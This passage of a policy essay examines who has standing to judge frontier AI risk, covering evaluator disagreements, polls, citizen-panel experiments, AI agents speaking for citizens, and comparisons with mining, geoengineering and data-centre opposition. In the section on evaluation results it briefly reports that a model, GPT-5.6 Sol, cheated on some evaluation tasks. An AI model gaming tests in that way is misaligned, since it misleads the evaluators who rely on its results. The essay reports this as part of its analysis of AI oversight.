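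The other view, that better tests would bring people together, holds up well for disagreements about measurement. A wider set of long tasks without loopholes would remove most of the spread in Sol's results. The London survey also supports this view. Among researchers who think that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who don't, and 2% named hype, compared with 10%. These groups disagree about what AI will be able to do, and time will settle some of that. But 8% of women named bias, compared with 4% of men, and a better forecast seems unlikely to change that.

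Ziosi and colleagues sort the unsolved problems of AI risk management into three types: a lack of scientific consensus, conflict with established risk frameworks, and poor implementation. They also say that planning choices determine which impacts get attention and how much risk is acceptable, but none of the three types is a plain disagreement about values. Readers could therefore conclude that research and better practice would solve every problem.

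One way to separate the two explanations is to give assessors the same evidence and see what they still disagree about. METR's review of the August report comes closest to this, and it suggests that shared evidence removes much of the disagreement. METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk was low and differed only over an early-warning line. However, both belong to a fairly small community with similar concerns, and a trade unionist or an election official who saw the same files might have asked for a different list of harms.

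The public can't run this test on METR's November assessment because of Anthropic's redactions. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations".

On the published record, missing evidence seems to explain most of the disagreement about what models can do, while values explain most of the disagreement about which harms matter and how much risk to accept. Both contribute to disagreement about estimates. Values had little effect on METR's figure of 1.9, but they strongly affected the judgement of whether 1.88 was close enough to 2.

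### Results that values don't change

Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of the 869 problems in ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. Someone who wants to ban the model and someone who wants to give it away would both get 341 if they used the same rule for what counts as solved. They might still disagree about whether 39% is alarming, particularly as some of the problems have no solution.

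Explanations can also hold regardless of people's values. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain Anthropic's acceleration, and that conclusion doesn't depend on whether anyone welcomes the acceleration. Likewise, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was far too lenient about its research threshold, but he agreed that Mythos 5.2 fell short of the threshold for novel biological weapons.

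Even for GPT-5.6 Sol, the disagreement is over how to score the attempts. Whether the model finished the task honestly, failed or cheated in each attempt is a matter of fact. METR may have missed some of the cheating, but others could correct that mistake. If evaluators published these outcomes for every task, readers could apply the scoring rule that suited their purpose and see how much it changed the result.

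## Whether public participation makes an AI risk judgement legitimate

The people who live with the risks of a new model have almost never had a say in how those risks are scored, which harms are listed or where the limit on risk is set. Giving them a say might make them more willing to accept the result, which would raise its perceived legitimacy. It might also give the assessor a better claim to decide, but polls can't show whether it does. Researchers know a fair amount about acceptance, though most of the evidence comes from decisions unrelated to AI.

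### Whom people trust to judge AI

Gallup found that 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to run AI safety tests and that 97% thought AI safety should be subject to rules. They agreed less on who should write the rules. The government was chosen by 54% and companies working together by 53%, so some people must have chosen both, but only 16% would let each company write its own. The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

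Who comes second depends on the question. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked who should determine its development. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations took the top three places, and AI companies came fourth. In Fathom's *AI Governance*, which reports whom people trust to govern AI, independent experts led again with 71%, but technology companies (61%) came ahead of federal agencies (51%). The two results needn't conflict, since someone can think regulators should be in charge and still have little trust in the current ones.

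Trust in the government to oversee AI seems to depend partly on who is in office. In CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, Democrats and independents shared that doubt, while Republicans, whose party held the presidency, were divided. For *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), Verasight asked people in June 2026, "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" Republicans were the group most likely to trust the government over Anthropic, but only 38% of them did, while 9% trusted Anthropic more and over half gave some other answer. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), people in Southeast Asia trust their own governments to regulate AI more than people in North America and Europe do.

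"Independent experts" is the most popular answer, but it is also the vaguest, and voters who give it may not be thinking of an evaluator like Accenture, which has other business with the company it evaluates. The polls offer little evidence that people want to judge the risks themselves. In Fathom's survey, 43% called community input in AI decisions "very important". The policy experts in the OECD's survey rated the public's input below that of academics and AI companies.

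### Do outsiders accept what a panel recommends?

Almost nobody will ever sit on a mini-public, so acceptance depends on how people react when they read about one. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) tested this in *Scaling Up?* with 1,309 Irish adults in December 2020 and January 2021. Participants read about a plan to pay every adult €200 a week, funded by higher taxes, and said whether they supported it. They then read an invented account of how Ireland decided. Some read that a citizens' assembly had advised on the plan, and others that there had been no assembly. In half the accounts parliament made the final decision, and in the other half voters did in a referendum. The decision was always the opposite of what the participant wanted, because people who get what they want tend to accept a decision however it was made.

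Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, ran a similar experiment on 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, in June and July 2020. Participants read invented newspaper articles about how the government spent an extra €10 million on transport. In some versions, a mini-public of 50 residents chosen by lot had recommended two measures, and the government adopted both, one or neither. The table shows how ratings from people who read these versions differed from those of people who read about a decision made without a mini-public.

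| What happened to the advice | What people rated | Ireland (scale of 0 to 10) | Flanders (scale of 1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | Fairness of the process | +0.96 | +0.64 |
| | Willingness to accept the decision | +0.58 | +0.45 |
| Ignored | Fairness of the process | +0.45 | −0.64 |
| | Willingness to accept the decision | +0.14 (not statistically significant) | −0.53 |

In both experiments, a panel helped modestly when the government followed its advice. In Ireland, willingness to accept parliament's decision rose from about 5.6 to 6.2 out of 10. A referendum raised it by 1.17 points, roughly twice as much.

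The Irish and Flemish results differ on what happens when the government ignores the panel, perhaps because the comparison groups differed. Everyone in the Irish experiment first read that the decision could go to an assembly. Those who then learned there had been none may have felt the government had denied them something, which would make even an ignored assembly look good by comparison. The Flemish comparison group read nothing about a panel, which is closer to how people usually hear about a decision, so the Flemish warning probably deserves more weight.

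An older experiment that Van Dijk and Lefevere describe also found that giving people a say without influence can backfire. One player divided $20 and always kept $17. People who had been able to speak before the division thought the player was less fair than people who had kept silent did.

Adopting only some of a panel's recommendations may also reduce support. When the Flemish government adopted one of the panel's two proposals, support fell slightly below the level without a panel, although this comparison was exploratory. Yet partial adoption is the most common outcome. Van Dijk and Lefevere cite an OECD count of 55 mini-publics in which governments carried out some of the recommendations in about five cases out of ten, all of them in about four out of ten, and none in about one out of ten.

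How much people like the outcome also matters. The Flemish participants had ranked eight transport measures beforehand, so the researchers could tell how well the result suited each of them. When the government followed the panel, people thought the process fairer whether or not they liked the result. But among those who got the measures they least wanted, the rise in willingness to accept the decision could have been due to chance. The Irish result is more encouraging, since everyone in that study had lost. The gains there also came mainly from people with little trust in politicians, whom an AI regulator might find hardest to persuade.

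Participants may not need to be chosen by lottery for the public to see a process as legitimate. Jacobs and Kaufmann, in *The right kind of participation?*, found that people saw a process with a mini-public, whose members are chosen by lottery, as more legitimate than one with no participation, but no more legitimate than one that anybody could join. Britain's open debate on GM crops might therefore have won as much acceptance as a panel chosen by lottery. A lottery still gives a fairer picture of what people want, but the public may not see the process as more legitimate for that reason.

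*Empowered minipublics for democratic renewal* reports experiments in the United States, Ireland and Finland in which citizens were very reluctant to give citizen panels (mini-publics) binding power. They were more willing if the panel was large or reached its recommendations by a large majority. So the public doesn't want authorities to hand the decision to a panel, but may resent it if they overrule one.

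In all these experiments, participants spent a few minutes reading about a hypothetical government decision on benefits or buses. Nobody knows whether people would react the same way to a company's decision about a small chance of mass death.

### An AI display for the losing side

Political scientists call it losers' consent when people who don't get their way still accept the result. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tried to increase it with AI. They recruited 181 American crowd-workers to vote on three workplace policies, including a $30 minimum wage. Some first gave an AI interviewer a 45-minute account of their lives and opinions. Some explored a display of other participants, with recordings of people explaining their views. All of them then learned that each vote had gone against them.

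People who saw the display trusted the decision more (by 0.71 standard deviations) and said they understood it better (by 0.77). They were only slightly more willing to comply with it (by 0.34), and this difference fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). Their opinions of the policies themselves barely changed.

The interview made people feel more heard but had no clear effect on trust. It also seems to have weakened the display's effect on trust:

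Without an interview: 0.71

With an interview: 0.71 − 0.53 = 0.18

Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had given an interview were more bothered by losing because they felt more invested, much like the people who spoke up before the $20 was divided. One interviewee who had not seen the display said, "When it went my way... they must have listened."

The researchers also rigged the display, choosing which profiles each person saw so that the crowd appeared to oppose whatever that person wanted. This was a reasonable way to make sure that everyone lost, but it means that people came to trust a majority the researchers had assembled for them. A company or government could do the same and gain perceived legitimacy it did not deserve.

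### What companies and governments have asked the public

AI companies began to consult the public in 2023, soon after ChatGPT became popular. In one early project, OpenAI and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project ran an assembly on AI risks. In another, Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public proposed and voted on rules for one of Anthropic's models. Meta held forums with a Stanford University laboratory. According to *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026), these forums have since grown into a cross-industry effort that asks people around the world how companies should design AI.

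Brazil consulted widely while writing its AI bill, as Ter-Minassian (2025) describes in *Democratizing AI Governance*. One of the newest projects is an experiment in which researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago had AI agents speak for members of the public (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*).

| Process | Who set the question | Who took part | Was acceptable risk on the agenda? | What changed afterwards |
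|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-prioritisation assembly, 2023 | Collective Intelligence Project and OpenAI | About 1,000 Americans | Only which risks matter most | OpenAI received advice and kept the decisions |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic | About 1,000 Americans | No, it covered how a chatbot should behave | Anthropic trained a test model on the rules, and later added one principle, on disability, to Claude's |
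| Meta's forum on generative AI, 2023 | Meta and Stanford | People in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | No, it covered how chatbots should behave | Meta received advice and kept the decisions |
| Brazil's AI bill, 2022 to 2024 | A commission set up to draft the law | Specialists, organisations and others at hearings, but no citizen panel | Partly, through rules on which systems need an impact assessment | The Senate passed the bill, but it is unclear how much the contributions affected it |
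| Cross-industry forum | A group of companies, building on Meta's work with Stanford | People in several countries | No, it covers how companies should design AI | The companies receive advice |
| Google DeepMind experiment, 2026 | The researchers | 746 Americans, with AI agents | No, it covered how to divide a safety budget | Nothing, since there was no real budget |

None of these processes asked people how large a chance of catastrophe they would accept. The 2023 assembly came closest, but someone who ranks biological weapons above job losses hasn't said whether a 0.15% yearly chance of an attack is tolerable. Some participants also seem to have had little preparation. Collective Constitutional AI was meant to produce rules for a chatbot, and one of the resulting statements was that AI "should be more convenient".

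Rose lists newer American efforts, including a civic assembly on AI in Snohomish, panels in Utah and the state programme Engaged California. Public bodies have more reason than a company to ask awkward questions. But no American state or county licenses frontier models, so even a panel with a clear view on acceptable risk would have to pass that view on to someone else.

### Asking for advice and keeping the power

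DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* reports a speech by Claudia Chwalisz, whose organisation promotes citizens' assemblies. She welcomed AI companies' experiments with public participation as building blocks. But she pointed out that the companies set the agenda, often keep the main questions off it, and have no obligation to follow the answers. Some exercises took place only online, drew on narrow samples or filtered out people who knew nothing about AI. She asked whether such processes could ever amount to democratic oversight or were "sophisticated forms of legitimacy-seeking".

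The table mostly supports her description of who holds the power. The experiments also suggest that a company can lose by consulting people and then ignoring them, so it has a reason to ask only questions whose answers it would be willing to follow. A company can easily adjust how a chatbot behaves, but cancelling a model that has cost it billions would be much harder. The subjects that companies have chosen fit this pattern, though the table can't show what the companies intended.

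*Justification, Critique and Deliberative Legitimacy* makes a more general objection, which applies to governments too. It argues that a decision is legitimate when citizens actively demand a justification from those in power. A mini-public that an authority commissions may serve the authority instead, and can even weaken citizens' demand for justification. This seems too pessimistic about panels such as South Korea's on the two reactors, which told the president to break a promise. The objection fits the company exercises better, because OpenAI, for example, didn't have to justify any release to the 1,000 people it consulted.

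Advice can improve a decision even if nobody has to take it. Rose, who worked on Meta's forums and is now at IBM, wants the public to set values and priorities while experts decide how to carry them out. The principle on disability is a small example of advice that had some effect. The Cumbrian farmers had no power over the ministry, but it would have done better to listen to them.

Rose's evidence that participation also rebuilds trust is weaker. He cites Audrey Tang, a former digital minister of Taiwan, who credits new digital tools and changes in values and communication with raising citizens' trust from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. But Taiwan elected a different party in 2016 and then handled the first year of Covid-19 unusually well, so participation can't explain the whole increase.

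The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that AI needs more public participation. He thinks participation uses a lot of resources, and would rather improve the democratic quality of the agencies and executives that already govern. A public authority with a legal mandate and open procedures could follow his advice. The advice is less useful to people who live under a company's decisions, since they have no such agency to improve.

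The advisory exercises can therefore be useful, because they bring in knowledge the company lacked. They do much less to give it the right to impose a risk. If OpenAI asks 1,000 Americans which dangers worry them and then decides by itself how much danger to accept, it has no more authority to make that decision than it had before.

### Choosing the limit in advance

Some evidence about frontier AI stays secret. A panel of residents would have seen little more of the redacted evidence behind METR's November study than the public did.

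There may also be very little time for the public to take part. The French Citizens' Convention on Climate held seven sessions over several months, but Anthropic changed its verdict on its research threshold the day after it released Mythos 5.2. Ter-Minassian sets out the argument that urgent decisions need experts, and gives the Covid-19 lockdowns as an example.

Both problems shrink if the public chooses the limit before the evidence arrives. A panel doesn't need to see any secret files to say how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. Suppose that a panel had met in early 2026 and decided that wrongly missing a doubling in the pace of AI research would be ten times as bad as wrongly declaring one. The formula from the meat inspectors gives the probability at which the company should act:

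1 ÷ (1 + 10) ≈ 9%

Anthropic's November figures implied a probability of very roughly 32%, so the company should have acted as though it had crossed the threshold. An evaluator with access to the secret evidence could have applied the panel's rule in an afternoon.

The comparison with a pandemic is also misleading, because people die while officials wait during an outbreak, whereas a company that delays a release usually loses only money and time. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that it can wait. The exception is when a model is urgently needed, for example to defend against attacks by another company's model.

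This only partly solves the problem of secrecy. A panel might accept more risk if it knew that a reckless competitor was three months behind, but a company might refuse to reveal that. A few members could see such material under a duty of confidence, but everyone else would have to trust them. A limit can also go out of date because the technology changes so fast, so the panel would have to meet again, perhaps every year.

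### Who briefs the panel

Residents know little about biological weapons or AI research, so they depend on whoever explains these subjects to them. Members of the French convention sometimes felt that experts were steering them, particularly when the advice conflicted with members' own priorities. Activists also lobbied them near the venue. The 150 members were still active enough to produce 149 proposals. But the government weakened many of the main ones, and it rejected 53% of the recommendations outright, according to a count cited by Germann and colleagues.

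South Korea dealt with this by letting both sides write the briefing book. That would be harder for frontier AI, because a briefing team drawn from AI companies and their evaluators could look balanced but leave out people who would consider different harms.

Organisers could find out how much the briefing matters by running two panels with different briefing teams. If one panel accepts a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of attack and the other accepts 1 in 2,000, the difference is small compared with the gaps between existing industrial limits. If the second panel instead accepts only 1 in a million, the difference probably reflects the briefings more than the public's views.

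### A panel for eight billion people

A national panel, like a national regulator, excludes people in other countries. A global panel could include them. If organisers filled 1,000 places in proportion to population, Nigeria would get about 29 and the United States about 42. But each person's chance of serving would be roughly one in 8 million, and no world authority could promise to follow its advice.

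That second difficulty is serious, because in the experiments nearly all the gain in acceptance came when the government followed the panel. A global panel could still shame governments and companies. It could also show whether people in different countries want very different limits, which nobody knows yet. Some of its findings might differ from those of existing research, which comes mostly from rich Western countries.

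Van Dijk, Pow and Marien report in *How minipublics can help democracy* that people outside a mini-public support it more when they see its members as people like themselves. A resident of Lagos may not feel that way about a panel on which Nigerians hold 29 of 1,000 seats. Regional panels might do better, but they would produce several limits for a single model.

### Letting AI speak for people

AI might let far more people take part than a citizens' assembly can hold. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, want AI to summarise thousands of comments, keep discussions civil and prompt people to reflect, while people deliberate and decide. They also warn that language models lean towards Western values, tend to flatter their users and often leave minority views out of summaries. Leaving out minority views is especially bad in a discussion of risk, because the people in the most danger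 may be a minority.

Anthis and colleagues went further and built a system in which an AI agent interviews a person and then argues on their behalf with other agents, while another AI system drafts the policy. They first tried this with 1,000 discussions among agents representing invented people. The agents agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible point. The researchers then made the agents divide a fixed budget among four safety priorities, so that more money for one meant less for another.

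In nearly 6,000 of these budget discussions, agents had more influence if they wrote longer messages, were less cooperative, stated their preferences in numbers or spoke later. Agents running on Claude also had more influence than the others, and those running on Mistral had less. If real decisions worked like this, people could gain influence by telling their agents to be stubborn or by paying for better ones.

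The 746 human participants each tried three methods. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they spoke for themselves in a discussion with AI agents, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them, and 6.1 when a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. On a separate satisfaction questionnaire, having an agent made up 68% of the gap between the single system and speaking for oneself. On the simple ratings it made up about half:

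(6.9 − 6.1) ÷ (7.6 − 6.1) ≈ 53%

Participants thought the process was about as fair when an agent spoke for them as when they spoke for themselves. But no participant talked to another person in any of the three methods, and no real money depended on the result. About 80% were at least moderately worried that somebody could manipulate such a system.

An agent can also misrepresent its person. In Fulay and colleagues' study, a model predicted people's positions from their interviews with 82% accuracy. Suppose that 55% of a country wants a strict limit and the agents get 18% of people on each side wrong:

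0.55 × 0.82 + 0.45 × 0.18 ≈ 53% in favour

The majority survives, because many of the errors cancel out. If the agents misread only the supporters, it disappears:

0.55 × 0.82 ≈ 45% in favour

A small bias in one direction can do more damage than a larger number of random mistakes, and a company that supplied the agents could introduce such a bias without anyone noticing.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that AI agents could discuss information that companies and governments can't show the public, but they haven't tested this. An agent could use METR's redacted evidence to argue on behalf of a resident of Lagos, but the resident couldn't check what the agent had read or why it conceded a point. Lafont feared that people would defer blindly to strangers. Here they would defer blindly to software, possibly written by the company whose model it was judging.

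AI agents that speak for invented people have a more basic limit, because a program that imitates people of a certain age and occupation does not give those people a hearing or obtain their consent to a risk. The agents might still produce a useful objection that the experts had missed.

### When a say is worth having

The experiments provide fairly good evidence that whoever asks the public should be willing and able to act on the answer, and should say so beforehand. Since people don't want panels to have binding power, an authority could promise to follow the advice unless it publishes good reasons for refusing. That seems sensible, but the Irish and Flemish experiments didn't test whether a good explanation makes a refusal easier to accept.

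Other conditions rest more on argument than on data. The company under assessment shouldn't choose the panel's question alone, because it can then avoid asking how much risk is acceptable. The panel should set that limit before anyone knows the test results, and people with different worries should brief it. AI can help with translation and summaries if members can check the output, but it shouldn't replace the members.

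Even under these conditions, participation would probably make only a modest difference to how many people accept a decision. Its effect on the right to decide could be larger, at least within the country that holds the panel. Nobody has yet asked a panel to set a limit on catastrophic risk from AI, so residents may find the question impossible or disagree too much to answer it. If they can answer it, the auditor in the invented biological case would have a better limit to check against than the company's own 0.2 deaths a year.

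## Whether ideas from mining fit a technology without a local community

People who live beside a mine can sometimes stop it, whereas a citizens' panel can only advise an AI company to hold back a model. Some writers therefore think that AI companies should also need a social licence, meaning the acceptance of the people they affect. It is fairly clear who those people are when they all live near a mine, but much less clear whose acceptance a company in California needs when it exposes most of the world to the same risk.

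### What AI companies share with mining companies

The comparison dates back to at least 2022, when an article in Fortune said that companies should earn a social licence before they deploy AI and then keep it. BCG, a consultancy, likewise wrote that a business must obtain "society's explicit approval".

There is a good case for applying ideas from mining to frontier AI. A mine's owners profit from it while its neighbours live with the dust. Similarly, an AI company's owners profit from a model that might help somebody attack people who have never used it. A mining permit at least shows that an official looked at that particular mine. In the United States and the EU, a company doesn't need a permit to release a frontier model, so the legality of a release is even weaker evidence that anyone agreed to it.

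Companies can also lose trust while their products improve. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that AI systems already govern people in a sense, because they influence what people see and which opportunities they get. It draws a warning from social media, where better and more useful systems still provoked a backlash because people did not accept that the platforms had a right to so much power. If that is correct, an AI company could make its models very safe and still lose public acceptance.

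These are good reasons to think that obeying the law isn't enough. But they leave open whose acceptance a company should seek and how those people could refuse. Supporters of the idea also often have in mind a much narrower permission than permission to expose strangers to a chance of mass death. Oleszczuk and Greene-Dewasmes (2026), in *Why AI and data centre growth risks stalling without a social licence*, write mainly about buildings. They quote Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who said the industry must earn "the social permission to consume energy".

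### A mine and a frontier model

| | Mine | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Who is affected? | Mostly people nearby, along the roads and downstream | Possibly anyone, including people who never use it |
| Who can refuse? | Residents, who can vote, sue or block a road | Users can leave, but other people have nothing to withdraw |
| What does refusal cost the developer? | Up to about $20 million a week at a very large mine | One subscription at a time, unless a government or big customer refuses |
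| Can the company share the benefits? | Yes, through jobs, royalties and payments to a known town | Only thinly, through taxes, cheap access or new medicines |
| Can anyone undo the harm? | Sometimes, though polluted rivers may take decades to recover | The company can switch off a model it hosts, but can't recall one that people have downloaded or reverse an attack |
| Whom would a survey sample? | Households near the mine and downstream | Users, citizens of one country or the whole world, with no agreed answer |

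The difference is partly one of degree. At Ok Tedi, sediment from the mine travelled far down the river, so even there the company had trouble working out who its neighbours were. The cost of refusal differs much more sharply. Suppose that a subscription to an AI model costs $20 a month:

Cost of blockading a very large mine for a year: 52 × $20 million = $1.04 billion

Cost of losing one subscriber for a year: 12 × $20 = $240

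Subscribers who would have to leave: $1.04 billion ÷ $240 ≈ 4.3 million

A few hundred residents who control the road to a mine can do as much financial damage as 4.3 million AI subscribers, most of them strangers to each other, who all cancel at once. The residents also benefit more directly, because their river stays clean if the blockade works, while a subscriber who cancels is in just as much danger from a biological attack as before.

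### A health scheme that patients rejected

England's care.data scheme lost public acceptance even though it had no local community around it. Under a 2012 law, family doctors had to send data from patients' records to a national agency every month unless the patient opted out. The scheme's aims included better care, medical research and economic growth.

The NHS sent leaflets to 26.5 million households, according to *Liminality and the Limits of Law in Health Research Regulation*. In *The social licence for research*, Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods (2015) write that the leaflets explained the benefits of sharing data but not the risks, and did not include an opt-out form. The leaflets hardly mentioned care.data, apart from directing people to a website, and could easily have passed for junk mail. Opposition from patients and doctors led the NHS to suspend the scheme in February 2014, within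 weeks of the campaign's start. It later closed care.data for good, after an official review recommended a model of consent that went further, according to the NHS's *Review of health and care data security and consent*.

Carter and colleagues think the scheme was lawful but lacked a social licence. People expected their doctor to keep their secrets, and they didn't know which companies might see the data or whether the public would get anything in return. The paper proposes three conditions for a licence: reciprocity, which begins with real two-way communication; non-exploitation; and serving the public good. A licence doesn't require everyone to agree, but reasonable citizens should find both the process and the result defensible.

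None of these conditions depends on where people live, so they could apply to an AI company. But Carter and colleagues used the idea of a licence to explain a controversy after it happened, so the case doesn't show that meeting their conditions would have saved the scheme. The official review found that people broadly trusted the NHS with confidential data. A national survey about trust in the NHS could therefore have missed the problem, just as a survey about trust in an AI company could miss what people think of one of its models.

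Patients also had an advantage that most people exposed to frontier AI lack, because those who opted out withheld records the scheme needed and protected their own privacy. Nobody can protect themselves from a biological attack by opting out.

### A balloon flight in Sweden

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. Harvard researchers designed an experiment called SCoPEx to release particles from a high-altitude balloon and measure how they behaved. They planned to test the balloon in northern Sweden in June 2021, without releasing any particles.

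According to Inside Climate News' *An Indigenous Group's Objection to Geoengineering Spurs a Debate About Social Justice*, the Saami Council, which represents organisations of the Indigenous Saami people, objected that nobody had consulted the Saami about research on and above their lands. The council also opposed developing solar geoengineering anywhere. Harvard's advisory committee recommended suspending flights in Sweden until the public there had been able to take part, and the Keutsch Group, which ran the experiment, agreed.

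Harvard ended the whole project in March 2024. Campaigners count this as a victory, and Geoengineering Monitor's *The HOME! Alliance celebrates the defeat of a high-profile solar geoengineering experiment* (2024) credits years of international pressure. The project's leader, Frank Keutsch, said instead that it was "time to focus on other innovative research avenues", according to Scientific American. The university's announcement, Shaw and Stock's *An Update on SCoPEx*, doesn't mention the Saami. Their objection clearly helped to stop the Swedish test, but it is uncertain how much it had to do with the end of the project three years later.

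The Saami had a strong claim to a say about flights over their own land, but no stronger claim than other people to decide whether anyone should study geoengineering. The Christian Science Monitor's *Solar geoengineering Not in our skies say Indigenous groups* reports that Keutsch pointed to support for the research among people from countries more vulnerable to climate change. A farmer in Bangladesh also has a stake in the research if geoengineering could spare her a flood, but she has no say over a launch site. The Saami Council itself wants a global dialogue that includes the people climate change affects most, which would give her a hearing.

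People in one place can sometimes stop a global project, but they can't accept its risks for everyone else. If the Saami had welcomed the balloon, hardly anyone would have taken that as permission from the rest of the world to dim the sun.

### Mining where nobody lives

Deep-sea mining companies want to collect lumps of metal-rich rock from the floor of the Pacific, several kilometres down. Nobody lives there, so no local community can block a road to stop the mining. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the seabed outside national waters is the common heritage of mankind, and the International Seabed Authority controls mining there on behalf of the convention's members.

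Governments and campaigners therefore do much of what neighbours do on land. By mid-2025 nearly 40 countries had called for a ban, moratorium or pause on deep-sea mining. Campaigners also targeted the industry's future customers. In 2021 BMW, Volvo, Google and the battery maker Samsung SDI promised not to buy metals from the deep sea until scientists understood the risks better.

These stand-ins have their own interests. Nauru, a Pacific island state, sponsors one of the mining ventures and hopes to earn money from it. The United States never joined the convention, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under American law. So even with a treaty and a dedicated authority, one powerful government can try to go ahead without the others. No authority with comparable powers exists for frontier AI, and many of the leading developers are American.

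### Data centres and their neighbours

Data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models, are the part of the AI industry most like a mine. They occupy a specific site, use local water and usually need local permits, and people living nearby have become very effective at opposing them.

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports Data Center Watch's count for the second quarter. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives third-quarter figures from another tracker, Relae, which counted only projects that community opposition had stopped.

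| US projects in 2026 | Number | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| January to March, blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| April to June, blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July to September, stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

Relae's figure of 16 projects was up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and stopped four more through zoning bans, and the developers withdrew the other five.

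On 3 November voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Many measures still allow some building. A common type caps a data centre's power demand at 25 megawatts, and others pause approvals for a limited time, such as 180 days. Some places now require voters' approval for large projects, which is about the closest local law comes to a formal social licence. A Kansas measure bans the data centres that use the most water for ten years, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Data Center Resistance, a group quoted in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), says technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns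 by about 100 to 1.

Data centres also face opposition outside the United States. According to The Straits Times' *The great data centre slowdown has begun*, more than 100 groups began protests across 15 European countries on 6 November, and residents have also objected in Chile, India, Japan, Malaysia and Indonesia.

Local restrictions have slowed data center construction much less than one might expect from their number. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026) describes an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which compared the restrictions with the records of thousands of projects. SemiAnalysis expected the restrictions to delay about 2.3 gigawatts of capacity, and forecast that 38 gigawatts would open in 2027. Moratoria usually block only new applications, so they don't affect buildings that already have permits. The estimate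 leaves out a pause on permits in Texas, which could be important.

Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) used satellite images to count buildings as work began. Developers began building 28% less capacity from July to September than in the previous quarter, but October was the second-biggest month on record. Companies announce far more data centres than they build, so the trackers' totals can be this large while construction continues. The Week's *Data centers* notes that shortages of workers, gas turbines and grid connections also delay projects, so opponents aren't responsible for every delay.

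Politicians may soon strengthen the opposition. Cleanview counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause, and these states have 41% of the country's planned capacity.

### What a town can get in return

A company can also negotiate a community benefit agreement with its neighbours, in which it makes enforceable promises about, for example, pollution or local jobs. *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), supports these agreements but warns that they depend on a community's bargaining power.

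Amazon paid $427 million for a former university campus in Loudoun County, Virginia, and planned four data centres there. After widespread opposition, it agreed never to build any on the site and to give the county 25 acres and $5 million for housing, according to Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026), a blog post that relies on a Washington Post report. The package was worth about $70 million. Loudoun could turn Amazon down partly because it already had more than 230 data centre buildings, which paid for roughly 39% of its budget. A poor county with no other investors might have accepted the data centres for much less.

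The National Law Review advises developers to ask whether their benefit agreements are likely to build support and reduce the risk of a ballot challenge. Owen and Kemp complained that mining companies used the social licence in the same way, to manage opposition.

### Accepting the building and accepting the model

Approval or rejection of a data centre is not good evidence of what people think about the models inside it. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, reports that voters' concerns in November included electricity costs, land use and local control. A limit of 25 megawatts addresses worries about the grid, but not the risk that a model could help someone make a weapon. The building may also run ordinary internet services, and residents usually can't know which models a company will train there in five years.

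Polls can mix the two questions. In an NBC exit poll reported in Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The figure covers both, so it can't show how many were thinking about dangerous models and how many about their electricity bill.

IHRB sees the backlash against data centres and the unease about frontier models as parts of one failure, because in both cases the people affected have little influence. That describes the complaint fairly, but the affected people are different. Nscale is building a large data centre campus in West Virginia for Anthropic. Even if every household nearby welcomed it for the tax revenue, they would not have accepted the risks of frontier models on behalf of people in Lagos.

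Could a town refuse a building because it objected to the models? The Saami did something similar with the balloon. But a data centre, unlike a mine, can go somewhere else. Suppose that a company has 20 suitable towns to choose from, and each independently has a 75% chance of refusing:

Chance that all 20 refuse: 0.75^20 ≈ 0.3%

A mining company with a single deposit would face the full 75%. Towns can also refuse together, as they do when a governor pauses permits for a whole state, and a pause across the nine states that Cleanview counted would be much harder to avoid than one town's vote. Even then, the companies could build in other states or abroad and still run the models they already have.

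### When everyone is affected

Under the all-affected principle in political philosophy, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The principle is useful for a mine because it extends consultation from the village beside the dam to the town downstream, even if they are in different provinces.

The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle, taken literally, gives nearly everybody a say about nearly everything. Who is affected depends on what the decision turns out to be, so nobody can list the participants beforehand without including everyone whom any possible decision might affect. For the release of a new model, that includes people who might be killed with the model's help and patients who would miss a new medicine if the company held the model back.

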